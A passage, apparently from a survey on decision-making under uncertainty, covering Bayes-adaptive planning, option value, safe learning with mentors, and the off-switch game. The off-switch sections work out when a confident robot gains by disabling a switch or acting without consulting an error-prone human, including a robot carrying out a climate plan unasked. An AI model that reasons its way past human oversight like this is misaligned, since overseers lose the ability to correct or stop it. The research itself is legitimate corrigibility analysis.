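The flight example is small enough to solve by hand. After *n* questions there are 2^*n* possible sequences of answers, but the order of the answers doesn't matter, so the assistant needs to consider only *n* + 1 beliefs. Most problems have no such shortcut. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) cites a proof that planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. The paper's own agent plays a game in which it can ask a question or take a shot each turn, and it plans only one step ahead.

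Guez and colleagues' Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning keeps the long view but replaces exact calculation with simulation. It builds a tree of possible histories as follows:

1. Draw one hypothesis from the current belief.
2. Simulate an episode in which that hypothesis is true. At each point in the tree, favour actions that have done well in earlier simulations, with some preference for those that the search has rarely tried.
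3. On reaching the edge of the tree, extend it and finish the episode with a simple default policy.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every action along the path, then start again with a new draw.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. Each simulation uses a single hypothesis, but the method doesn't share the sampling planner's weakness because the simulated agent never sees which hypothesis that is. It chooses based on the history alone, and many hypotheses can produce the same history.

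In the flight example, 1,000 simulated questions would produce about 620 yeses, 560 from users who want the change and 60 from users who do not. Changing the booking after a yes therefore has an average value of (560 × 10 − 60 × 20)/620, or 7.10. The search finds the right value without applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. Guez and colleagues prove that the method converges to the Bayes-adaptive solution as the number of simulations grows.

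They tested it on problems where the agent had to learn how its world worked. On a ten-by-ten grid with one second of planning time per step, it scored 32.7, while three competing methods scored between 10.0 and 21.8. On a simpler problem with two loops, it scored 387.6 against 377 for Bayesian DP. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that the belief in such work usually covers transitions and not rewards. These scores therefore show that the search is efficient but provide little evidence about how well it would learn preferences.

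In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski extended the search to a person whose preferences and biases are both unknown. Each simulation draws a reward function and a set of biases, such as a reluctance to make large changes to a plan. The assistant recommends actions, the person decides whether to follow them, and the assistant learns from that decision. It can therefore choose a recommendation partly because different kinds of people would respond to it differently.

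In one experiment, simulated people managed stocks of three products over 50 steps. People working with an assistant that only gave advice earned 185.5 on average, compared with 123.7 for people working alone. An assistant that watched the person for ten steps and then took over earned 165.6. Another, which took over from the start but could hand back control for a step when unsure, earned 163.1. An assistant that knew the true reward function and did everything itself earned 187.6, barely more than people earned with advice.

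The authors attribute much of the advantage to people's ability to ignore bad advice. They found the same effect in a second task, planning a day trip, where advice beat the alternatives once the person had acted at least 18 times. But the simulated people followed the same model of human choice that the assistant used for planning, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

Other planners don't build a tree. Under the one-step rule of Cohn and colleagues, the agent computes the expected gain of each available question, subtracts the penalty for asking it, and asks the best one if the result is positive. They show that this is optimal when the agent can ask exactly one question and must then commit permanently to a policy. The rule accounts for long-term reward, since each answer leads to a new plan for the whole task, but it doesn't consider what the agent could learn after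 that answer.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues use a different shortcut, the Bayes risk. For each action, the agent calculates how much it expects to lose by taking that action instead of the one it would choose if it knew the truth. If the smallest of these expected losses is greater than the penalty for asking a question, the agent asks an expert what to do. In the flight example, changing the booking loses 20 with probability 0.3, an expected loss of 6, and leaving it alone loses 10 with probability 0.7, an expected loss of 7. The agent would therefore ask if the penalty were below 6.

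That value is right if the answer is certain to be correct, but 2.6 too high if the answer is correct 80 per cent of the time. The advantage is that the agent does not have to simulate answers and can still use the rule when it is also unsure how the world works. The agent then takes the action the expert recommends, so this kind of question is close to deferring.

### Experiments on asking an expert

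Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested the Bayes-risk rule on six standard problems with between 2 and 26 states. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent has to pick the other door using imperfect information from listening. The agent began without knowing the rewards, the transitions or how reliable its observations were, and it never observed a reward. It could ask a simulated expert for the correct action, with a penalty of 1 for each question. They compared this agent with a learner that used the same measure of risk but never asked, over 5,000 steps and ten repetitions.

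The agent that asked performed fairly steadily from the beginning, because the expert's advice made up for what it did not yet know. It generally asked less often as it learned. By the end, its reward was higher than that of the learner that never asked, by 60 on the tiger problem and by 125 on a grid with 25 states. On a shuttle-docking problem, the learner that never asked had nearly caught up.

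They also prove that the agent asks only finitely many questions, however long it runs. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis that disagreed with the others about what to do, and the penalty for asking outweighs the benefit of distinguishing hypotheses that are nearly alike. The proof assumes that answers eliminate hypotheses, but answers from an expert who is often mistaken would not.

The flight assistant is given the rate at which its user is right, 80 per cent. Real assistants seldom have this figure, and a wrong assumption about it can lead to worse decisions. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) studied an agent that chases a moving target and can spend a turn asking an adviser where to go. The agent was uncertain about the target's position, not anyone's preferences. An agent that never asked scored −10.77 per chase. When the adviser's suggestions were random,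 an agent that assumed a good adviser asked 21.6 times per chase and scored −15.01. Another agent kept a belief about the adviser's quality and updated it with each suggestion. It asked the random adviser only 0.33 times per chase and scored −11.28. With a good adviser, these last two agents scored almost the same, −7.34 and −7.36.

In a second task, collecting rock samples, each question carried a penalty of 1. The agent that was unsure about the adviser never asked, so it never discovered that good advisers were available, although an agent that assumed a good adviser gained from asking one. Asmar and Kochenderfer regard this as rational, because the unsure agent initially considered good advisers too unlikely to justify the penalty. A Bayes-adaptive agent, like the mean-reward caterpillar, can therefore fail to learn that a source is helpful, although it does consider finding out.

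Cohn and colleagues measured how much the one-step rule loses by looking only one step ahead. They used problems small enough to try every possible question, and an operator who always answered correctly. On a grid of nine squares with unknown rewards, the question the rule chose raised the agent's long-term reward by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.851 for a random question and 1.34 for the best single question they could identify with hindsight.

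When the agent could ask two questions, choosing both by the one-step rule gave 2.31. The best fixed pair gave 2.13, because it didn't let the agent use the first answer to choose the second question. In general, each additional question added less than the one before, so with any fixed deduction per question, asking more eventually made the agent worse off.

An agent using the one-step rule can also ask too much, unlike in the flight example. On a small tree-shaped problem, the rule gave a question a value of 0.0212. The question actually added only 0.0164 when one randomly chosen piece of information was going to arrive anyway, and 0.0121 when two were. An agent that does not expect to learn anything later will ask some questions whose answers it would soon have learned without asking.

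The rule also doesn't account for when to ask. Cohn and colleagues added a test for this. If every possible answer would lead to the same next action, the agent takes that action first and then reconsiders the question. When the agent was unsure where its moves would take it, the test increased the benefit of a question from 0.715 to 0.869, because by the time the agent asked, it knew which dangerous square it was near. When the agent was unsure about the rewards, the test made no difference, because that information was useful from the first step. Sattarifard (2024), in *To Ask or Explore*, finds that an agent that can ask for advice only once sometimes does better by waiting, even when the advice is free.

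## Waiting, delay and actions that cannot be undone

Waiting can help even when an agent has nobody to ask, because some information arrives by itself. Whether it helps depends on whether the assistant can reverse a change and whether it has to make the change to find out what the user thinks of it. Suppose the user in the flight example makes the same trip twice, a month apart. On each trip, the earlier flight is again worth +10 or −20, depending on the user, and the usual flight is worth 0. The assistant cannot ask questions, and the second trip counts as much as the first.

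### One uncertainty, three decisions

Suppose first that the airline has issued a joint ticket, so changing the first flight permanently changes the second. Before the second trip, the user will fill in a form that shows whether the earlier flight suits them. At a belief of 0.7, changing now has an expected value of 1 on each trip, for a total of 2. If the assistant waits, it gets no reward on the first trip but changes the second flight only if the user wants it, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the Bayes-adaptive planner waits. The mean-reward planner values the second trip at +1 whatever the form will show, so it compares 2 with 1 and changes both flights now.

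With separate tickets, the form arrives whether or not the assistant has changed the first flight, and the assistant can still choose either flight for the second trip. Changing the first flight is now worth 1 + 7 = 8, and waiting is still worth 7. Both planners make the change, and they do equally well because the mean-reward planner also reads the form and then replans the second trip.

Without the form, and with the belief lowered to 0.6, the assistant can learn what the user wants only by booking the earlier flight and seeing how the user reacts. The first trip has a mean reward of −2, but afterwards the assistant keeps the earlier flight only if the user liked it, which adds an expected 0.6 × 10 = 6. Trying the earlier flight is therefore worth 4, compared with 0 for not trying it, so the Bayes-adaptive planner makes the change. The mean-reward planner leaves both flights alone and does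 not learn what the user wants.

The table gives the same comparison for any belief *p*. In all three situations, the mean-reward planner changes the first flight when *p* is above 67 per cent.

| Situation | Value of changing the first flight | Value of leaving it alone | Bayes-adaptive planner changes it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ticket, form arrives | 60*p* − 40 | 10*p* | 80% |
| Separate tickets, form arrives | 40*p* − 20 | 10*p* | 67% |
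| Separate tickets, no form | 40*p* − 20 | 0 (for *p* up to 67%) | 50% |

Planning for what it may learn can make an assistant more cautious, bolder or neither, even when the user and the payoffs are the same. An assistant that can reverse a change may still be unable to repair the harm it caused. For example, if a user hated an early flight, the assistant can avoid booking another, but the user has still had to take the first one.

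### Option value

Economists analyzed cases like the joint ticket in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper from the same year, examined decisions to develop natural land when the development could not be undone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a two-period version. Developing the land in the first period commits the owner to development in the second, and the owner learns the true benefits when the second period begins.

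Fisher compares an owner who plans to use that information with one who replaces the uncertain benefits by their average. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have taken the averaging approach, which amounts to planning on the mean reward. If B(0) and B(1) are the second-period benefits of leaving the land alone and of developing it, the two owners' valuations of leaving it alone at first differ by

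E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}.

This difference is the quasi-option value. It is never negative, by the same argument that proves Good's theorem about free information. Fisher follows the economist Michael Hanemann in treating it as a value of information that only someone who has not yet acted can gain.

The OECD's three conditions for a quasi-option value are uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. For the assistant with the joint ticket, the quasi-option value is 7 − 1 = 6. This is more than the mean reward of 1 that the assistant gives up on the first trip by waiting, so it should wait. If the user might forget the form, and it arrives with probability *r*, the quasi-option value falls to 6*r*. Waiting is still better as long as *r* is above 1/6.

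Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to firms. It likens a chance to invest to a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $300, so a firm that had to build now or never should build. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

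The firm's reason to wait does not depend on a dislike of risk. Pindyck points out that the firm could remove the price risk by selling widgets on a futures market, and waiting would still be worth $86 more than building now. The assistant with the joint ticket also waits, even though it maximises a plain average.

Fisher argues that the environmental and financial versions of option value are equivalent. In the flight example, they favour the same decision but give different amounts. The environmental version gives 6, while Dixit and Pindyck's financial version compares being able to wait with having to act now or never, which gives 7 − 2 = 5. The difference of 1 is the mean reward of the first trip, which an assistant forced to decide at once would collect. Fisher's derivation cancels terms inside two maxima, which is valid only if someone who ignored the coming information would also wait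 at first.

The claim that irreversibility and learning favour holding back also has exceptions when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to act. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the claim holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### Acting in order to learn

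A firm should sometimes invest immediately even if it can never recover the money. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives two examples of projects with unrecoverable costs, one that the firm should start immediately and one that it should postpone.

The first project needs $1 now. That dollar completes it with probability 0.5, and otherwise it needs another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost of finishing it is $3, so a planner that used the average cost would reject it. But the firm can spend the first dollar and abandon the project if it needs more. This plan has an expected value of −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40. The firm learns nothing by waiting, because only starting the work reveals the cost.

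The other project costs $3 today and is worth $3.20. Next period its cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability, whether or not the firm has invested. Investing now earns $0.20, while waiting to see if the cost falls earns 0.5 × $1.20 = $0.60 on average, ignoring interest. Real projects often involve both kinds of uncertainty. Someone building a nuclear power station discovers engineering difficulties only by building, while wages and regulations change regardless.

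Researchers in reinforcement learning study the incentive to act through bandit problems, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and it sees only the reward of the option it chose. If an option turns out to be poor, the agent has lost one turn, but if it is good, the agent can choose it again on every later turn. Many algorithms therefore optimistically value an unfamiliar option as highly as the evidence allows, which leads the agent to try it.

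The number of later turns strongly affects when the assistant should act. Suppose the user's trips continue indefinitely, and each counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the assistant can learn only by trying the earlier flight, it should try it at any belief above 17 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when there are only two trips. If a change is permanent and the form arrives before the second trip, the assistant should be 95 per cent sure before making the change, compared with 80 per cent for two trips. The mean-reward planner's threshold stays at 67 per cent.

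An assistant that books a flight when it is 17 per cent confident that the user will like it expects to annoy the user five times out of six. The calculation includes the full −20 for each of those flights and still favours the experiment, but only because it assumes that the user's reaction will reveal their preference. Some users say nothing about a flight they disliked. If the assistant took that silence for approval, it would keep booking the wrong flight, and the experiment would have made matters worse.

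*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that optimism also depends on the agent being able to make up for early mistakes. That is a reasonable assumption for a few unwanted early flights, but not for a payment to a fraudster.

### When later rewards count for less

Information that arrives later is worth less to an agent that discounts the future. If the second of two trips counts γ times as much as the first, the assistant with the joint ticket compares 1 + γ for changing now with 7γ for waiting, so it stops waiting when γ falls below 1/6. The assistant that learns only by trying the earlier flight values the trial at −2 + 6γ, so it stops experimenting when γ falls below 1/3. When γ is below 1/6, the Bayes-adaptive planner therefore acts like the mean-reward planner in both situations, because discounting reduces its caution with the joint ticket as well as its willingness to experiment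 without the form.

Delay itself can also carry a penalty. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delaying it exceeds the expected value of the information the firm would gain by waiting. With no discounting, the assistant with the joint ticket should accept a penalty of up to 5 for waiting. If the form gave the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 4.4 instead of 7, and the largest acceptable penalty would fall to 2.4.

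Pindyck's factory example has the same trade-off without an explicit penalty. A firm that waits loses a year's sales, and the cheaper the factory, the less the firm gains from avoiding a bad investment. If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build immediately, even though the decision is just as irreversible and the future price just as uncertain as with a more expensive factory.

### What to do while the answer is pending

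So far the assistant has either acted or done nothing until the information arrived. But most tasks have many parts, and an agent waiting for an answer about one part can often work on the others. While the user decides about the flight, for example, the assistant could renew a travel insurance policy that the user needs either way. The best question therefore depends on what the agent will have done by the time the user answers.

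Cohn and colleagues choose the question and the behaviour in the meantime together. If *q* is a question and π a rule for acting until the reply arrives, the value of the pair is

Q(*s*, *b*, *q*, π) = −*c*(*q*) + *r*(*s*, *b*, *q*, π) + Σ T_q(*s*′ | *s*, π) Σ H_q(*b*′ | *b*) V(*s*′, *b*′).

Here *c*(*q*) is the penalty for asking, and *r* is the mean reward that the agent expects to collect before the reply. T_q gives the probability of each state the agent could be in when the reply arrives, discounted for the delay, and H_q gives the probability of each new belief. V is the value of the best plan from then on, assuming no further questions. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

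1. For each question, list the beliefs that the possible answers would produce.
2. For each state the agent could be in when the answer arrives, find the best plan under each of those beliefs and average their values.
3. Treat that average as a reward for being in that state when the answer arrives. Finding the best behaviour in the meantime is then an ordinary planning problem.
4. Choose the question and behaviour with the highest combined value.

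They tested this on the machine-assembly task, in which fittings are permanent and replies take two steps to arrive. The machine had three components with three possible types each. Fitting a component took two steps, so the agent needed at least six to finish, and it lost 0.2 for every step until then. Questions were free, and the discount factor was 0.9. In each of 180 trials, the agent considered ten equally likely, randomly generated sets of user preferences. One method never asked questions, and all the others had to ask exactly one, at the start.

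The joint method did best. The method that kept to the plan it would have followed without asking, and chose the best question for that plan, came second. The method that never asked came third. The method that asked the best question and did nothing until the reply came did worst. Its agent always heard the answer before fitting anything, but it finished two steps later, and that delay outweighed the benefit of the answer.

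The joint method was bound to win because, with one question at the start, it finds the best combination by construction. The rest of the ranking is more informative, since it shows that an agent that stops all work whenever it is unsure can serve its user worse than one that never asks. The second-place method did worse than the joint method because it fitted the components in a fixed order. It sometimes skipped a more useful question about a component because it would have fitted that component before the answer arrived. The joint method asked about the components it was less sure of and fitted the others while it waited.

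Planning this way took more computation because the agent had to consider 382 possible beliefs for every state it could reach. Grouping similar beliefs into 20 clusters gave nearly the same results and took about 30 per cent as long. The simulated user always answered correctly and took two steps, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people reply late or incorrectly.

### When a mistake is permanent

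If an agent can lose all future reward with one action, it may have no chance to learn from its mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*, but earns 0 forever once it takes action *b*. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both environments if it does not know which one it is in. A Bayes-adaptive planner that considers them equally likely can only guess, and half the time it ends up in what Kosoy calls a trap.

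Theorists measure such failures by regret, the amount by which an agent's total reward falls short of a reference policy's. They usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average shortfall per step approaches zero. They also want this to hold in every environment of some class, whereas a Bayes-adaptive planner does best only on average under its own prior. In an environment with traps, the agent needs another source of information to meet the stricter standard.

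Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis according to the current belief, and follow the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps.
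2. Before each action, check the hypotheses that remain. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, delegate the step.
3. Update the belief with everything observed, including what the advisor did, and drop hypotheses that have become very improbable.

With a discount factor of γ, the agent's effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations at most roughly as the 1/4 power. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer multiplies the bound on regret by 1,000 and the bound on delegations by about 10. The agent can also earn much more than its advisor. An advisor who avoids traps but otherwise acts at random would earn little, and so would an agent that always delegated to that advisor.

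All of the agent's hypotheses assign the same rewards, so the theorem covers uncertainty about how the world works, not about what a person wants. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, describes an earlier model that is closer to the preference problem, because only the advisor sees the reward. That model's guarantee required a stronger advisor, one who takes the best action more often than any other action. Kosoy considers even the weaker requirement unrealistic for humans, because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe.

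A perfectly safe mentor does not guarantee safety if the agent never sees the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and never observes its own payoffs. They prove that, in general, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one.

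The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. In each region, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about the other regions from the mentor's advice in one. The agent can't ask about most regions, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but over enough rounds harm becomes nearly certain.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if there were no catastrophes, and if advice carries over between similar situations. Under the second condition, called local generalization, using the mentor's advice from a nearby situation adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help when it has no nearby example of the mentor choosing the action it is about to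 take. The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

If *n* numbers describe a situation, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's shrinks as T^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to MDPs in which actions have lasting effects and the agent must also earn a high reward. In these MDPs, both regret and the number of questions grow at most as T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). All these rates ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

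These rates allow many questions. Over a million steps, the last formula gives about 32,000 questions if one number describes the situation, but about 530,000 if ten do, more than half of all steps. The paper acknowledges that its bounds barely improve on constant supervision when *n* is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Since the agent learns to match its mentor, it can learn the mentor's mistakes too, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn to perform better than a mediocre advisor.

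Neither of these agents plans over future beliefs. They ask because a situation is unfamiliar, without calculating whether the answer is worth the interruption, and the number of questions is bounded separately from regret in the theorems. Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoided Bayesian methods because those need a prior that includes the truth and can be very hard to compute. The drawback is that their agent may ask about an unfamiliar situation in which every action is harmless. The mentor also answers before the agent has to act, so the guarantee would not cover a reply that takes two steps, as in the machine-assembly task.

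Without a mentor, an agent can still protect itself by declining to act. In the model of *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent can always abstain for a reward of 0, while acting earns at most 1 and could lose any amount. The paper's algorithm experiments only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic, which limits it to situations fairly close to familiar ones. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help. An agent with a mentor can learn in such situations. In all of these models, however, the agent decides when to involve the human, who cannot step in uninvited.

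## Handing the decision to a human

An off switch lets a person step in uninvited, but only if the agent leaves the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem as a game with one move for a robot and one for a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth an amount U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot's goal is to get the human the highest payoff. It moves first and has three options:

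- **Act.** The robot carries out the action without giving the human a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the switch. The human gets U.
- **Defer.** The robot proposes the action and lets the human decide. The human gets U after approving it and 0 after pressing the switch.
- **Switch itself off.** The human gets 0.

This is a Bayes-adaptive problem with a single step of learning. The human's decision is an observation about U, which the robot takes into account before it moves.

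### Why an uncertain robot defers

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so its mean value is 10. Alice would approve in 60 per cent of cases, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

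A mean-reward planner would value deferring at only 0.6 × 10 = 6 and book at once, because it would not account for Alice refusing the bad bookings and approving the good ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to defer by

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human approves an action worth U. The first term is the value of deferring and the second is the value of the better alternative. For Alice's hotel, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

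Their first theorem covers a rational human, who approves every action worth at least 0 and refuses every other. Let G be the average gain from the good cases, Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], and let L be the average loss from the bad ones, Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]. Acting is worth G − L. Deferring is worth G, because the human blocks every loss. Switching off is worth 0. Subtracting the better alternative from G leaves

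Δ = min(G, L).

Neither G nor L can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Alice's hotel has G = 18 and L = 8. The flight assistant with a belief of 0.7 has G = 7 and L = 6, so it would gain 6 by deferring to a user who never made mistakes. Good's theorem on free information rests on the same argument.

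The theorem holds as long as the robot is not certain, but a confident robot has only a small incentive to defer. Neth changes Alice's possible values to range from −10 to 90, which makes Rob 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5.

A designer can strengthen the incentive, Δ, by making the robot less sure than the evidence warrants, but this lowers the human's payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this by simulating a robot that receives a noisy estimate of the human's preference before it moves, and varying how uncertain the robot remained afterwards. The human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss from extra uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, since a robot that ignores good evidence often proposes the wrong one.

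### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes approve or refuse actions against their own preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop it.

To model ordinary mistakes, they assume that the human approves with probability

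π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. A human with β close to 0 almost never errs, and one with a very large β decides nearly at random. With β = 5, the human approves an action worth +5 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth +20 about 98 per cent of the time, so most mistakes happen when little is at stake.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

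Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

C stands for a correction, in which the human overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the human corrects the robot by refusing the action, and if μ is negative, by approving an action the robot would have dropped. The term |μ| Pr(C) is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random.

The other term is the benefit of corrections that do depend on U. The slope π′ measures how quickly approval becomes more likely as the action gets better. If the human's answers don't depend on U, the slope is zero and deferring cannot help. The variance σ² multiplies the slope because an informative answer is more useful when the robot is more uncertain about U.

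The formula follows from an identity for normal distributions, E[U π(U)] = μ E[π] + σ² E[π′]. When μ is positive, the robot compares this value of deferring with μ, the value of acting. Subtracting μ gives σ² E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a refusal.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, reduce the condition to one line. Under the same assumptions, the robot should defer as long as

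|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With β = 5 and a standard deviation σ of 10, the robot defers if the mean is between −10 and 10. Halving σ to 5 shrinks that range to between −2.5 and 2.5. For the toddler's car, σ is small and β is large, so the mean falls well outside the range in which the car would defer.

A robot that reduces its belief to a single estimate has σ = 0, so it never has a positive incentive to defer to someone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tests this with robots that learn a person's utility function from comparisons between options. The experiment used 1,000 randomly drawn utility functions and gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons from each. A robot that planned on the most likely utility function never deferred. Robots that kept a full belief sometimes deferred, and the choice among three approximations for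 computing that belief made little difference.

### Deferring is not asking

When μ is positive, Δ also equals the probability of a refusal multiplied by the loss the robot would expect from acting after one. Deferring therefore beats acting only if a refusal would persuade the robot that the action is bad. But a robot that a refusal would persuade doesn't have to give up the decision, because it could ask the human and drop the action itself if the human refused.

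The flight assistant example shows where the two options differ. The table gives the value of each option when the user answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, before subtracting any penalty for interrupting the user.

| Belief that the user wants the change | Change now | Leave alone | Defer | Ask once, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −14 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 70% | +1 | 0 | +4.4 | +4.4 |
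| 95% | +8.5 | 0 | +7.4 | +8.5 |

At 70 per cent, the assistant would follow the user's answer whether it was yes or no, so deferring and asking are worth the same. At 95 per cent, deferring prevents four-fifths of the unwanted changes, which saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8. But the user also blocks a fifth of the wanted changes by mistake, which loses 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9. Deferring is therefore worth 1.1 less than changing the booking at once.

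An assistant that asks when its belief is at 95 per cent avoids this loss because it ignores a refusal, which would lower its belief only to about 83 per cent. Deferring is also a mistake at 20 per cent, because the user might approve a change that the assistant rightly expects to be bad.

For this user, deferring and asking have the same value when the belief is between 1/3 and 8/9, and deferring is worth less outside that range. The assistant therefore chooses to give up control only when it would have obeyed anyway. A designer who wants a refusal to hold even when the assistant is 95 per cent sure must rely on something other than the assistant's uncertainty, such as a switch the assistant cannot disable.

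### How few mistakes it takes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and allow any belief and any pattern of mistakes. Let *r*₊ be the probability that the human approves an action worth having, and *r*₋ the probability that the human refuses a harmful one. Deferring is then worth

*r*₊ G − (1 − *r*₋) L.

(The proof has this expression, but the statement of the theorem misprints the second term.) The value of acting is G − L, so deferring is better when *r*₋ L is greater than (1 − *r*₊) G, which means that the harm the human prevents outweighs the good the human blocks.

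Careless approvals harm the user, but only mistaken refusals therefore give a confident assistant a reason to bypass the switch. Suppose the flight assistant is 95 per cent sure that its user wants a change. If the user approves every wanted change but lets half of the unwanted ones through, deferring is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0, which is more than the 8.5 from acting. If the user instead blocks every unwanted change but refuses a fifth of the wanted ones, deferring is worth only 7.6.

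If both kinds of mistake have the same probability ε, an assistant that would otherwise act should act without consulting the human once ε exceeds L/(G + L). For Alice's hotel, with values from −40 to 60, the limit is 8/26, or 31 per cent. For the flight assistant, it is 46 per cent at a belief of 0.7 and 9.5 per cent at 0.95. When Alice's values range from −10 to 90, L is 0.5 and G is 40.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. If she misreports her wishes more often than that, Rob gets a higher expected payoff by booking without consulting her.

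This last case comes from Neth, and an error rate above 1.2 per cent is easy to imagine. A noisy line can turn a yes into a no, and people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves. Neth doubts that designers could solve the problem by making an assistant assume that people never mislead it, because such an assistant would do badly at tasks that need a realistic picture of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

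One reply is that Rob is right not to defer. With an error rate of 2 per cent, only about 16 per cent of Alice's refusals would be mistakes, but each of those would lose her 45 on average, while a genuine refusal would save her 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this reasoning for the toddler. Neth accepts it too if Rob's prior is reasonable, but points out that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If the robot's deference depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is probably just as hard. In a more serious example that Neth takes from Russell, a robot with a sufficiently confident prior would carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turned the sky orange, without asking anyone.

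With an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob values deferring at 39.68 and booking at 40, so a small bonus for deferring would change Rob's decision. But a fixed bonus becomes less effective as the stakes rise, which is when deference matters most. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, Rob would stop deferring at the same error rate, but the bonus needed to offset the difference would rise from 0.32 to 320.

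### Agents that avoid information

Neth's other argument is that some agents would rather not hear the answer. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its belief by Bayes' rule. An agent that fails either condition may turn down free information.

Neth cites the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent values a gamble by starting with the value of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the flight assistant follows this theory, uses squaring as the function, and is 92 per cent sure that the user wants the change. It values changing the booking now at −20 + 0.92² × 30, or 5.39.

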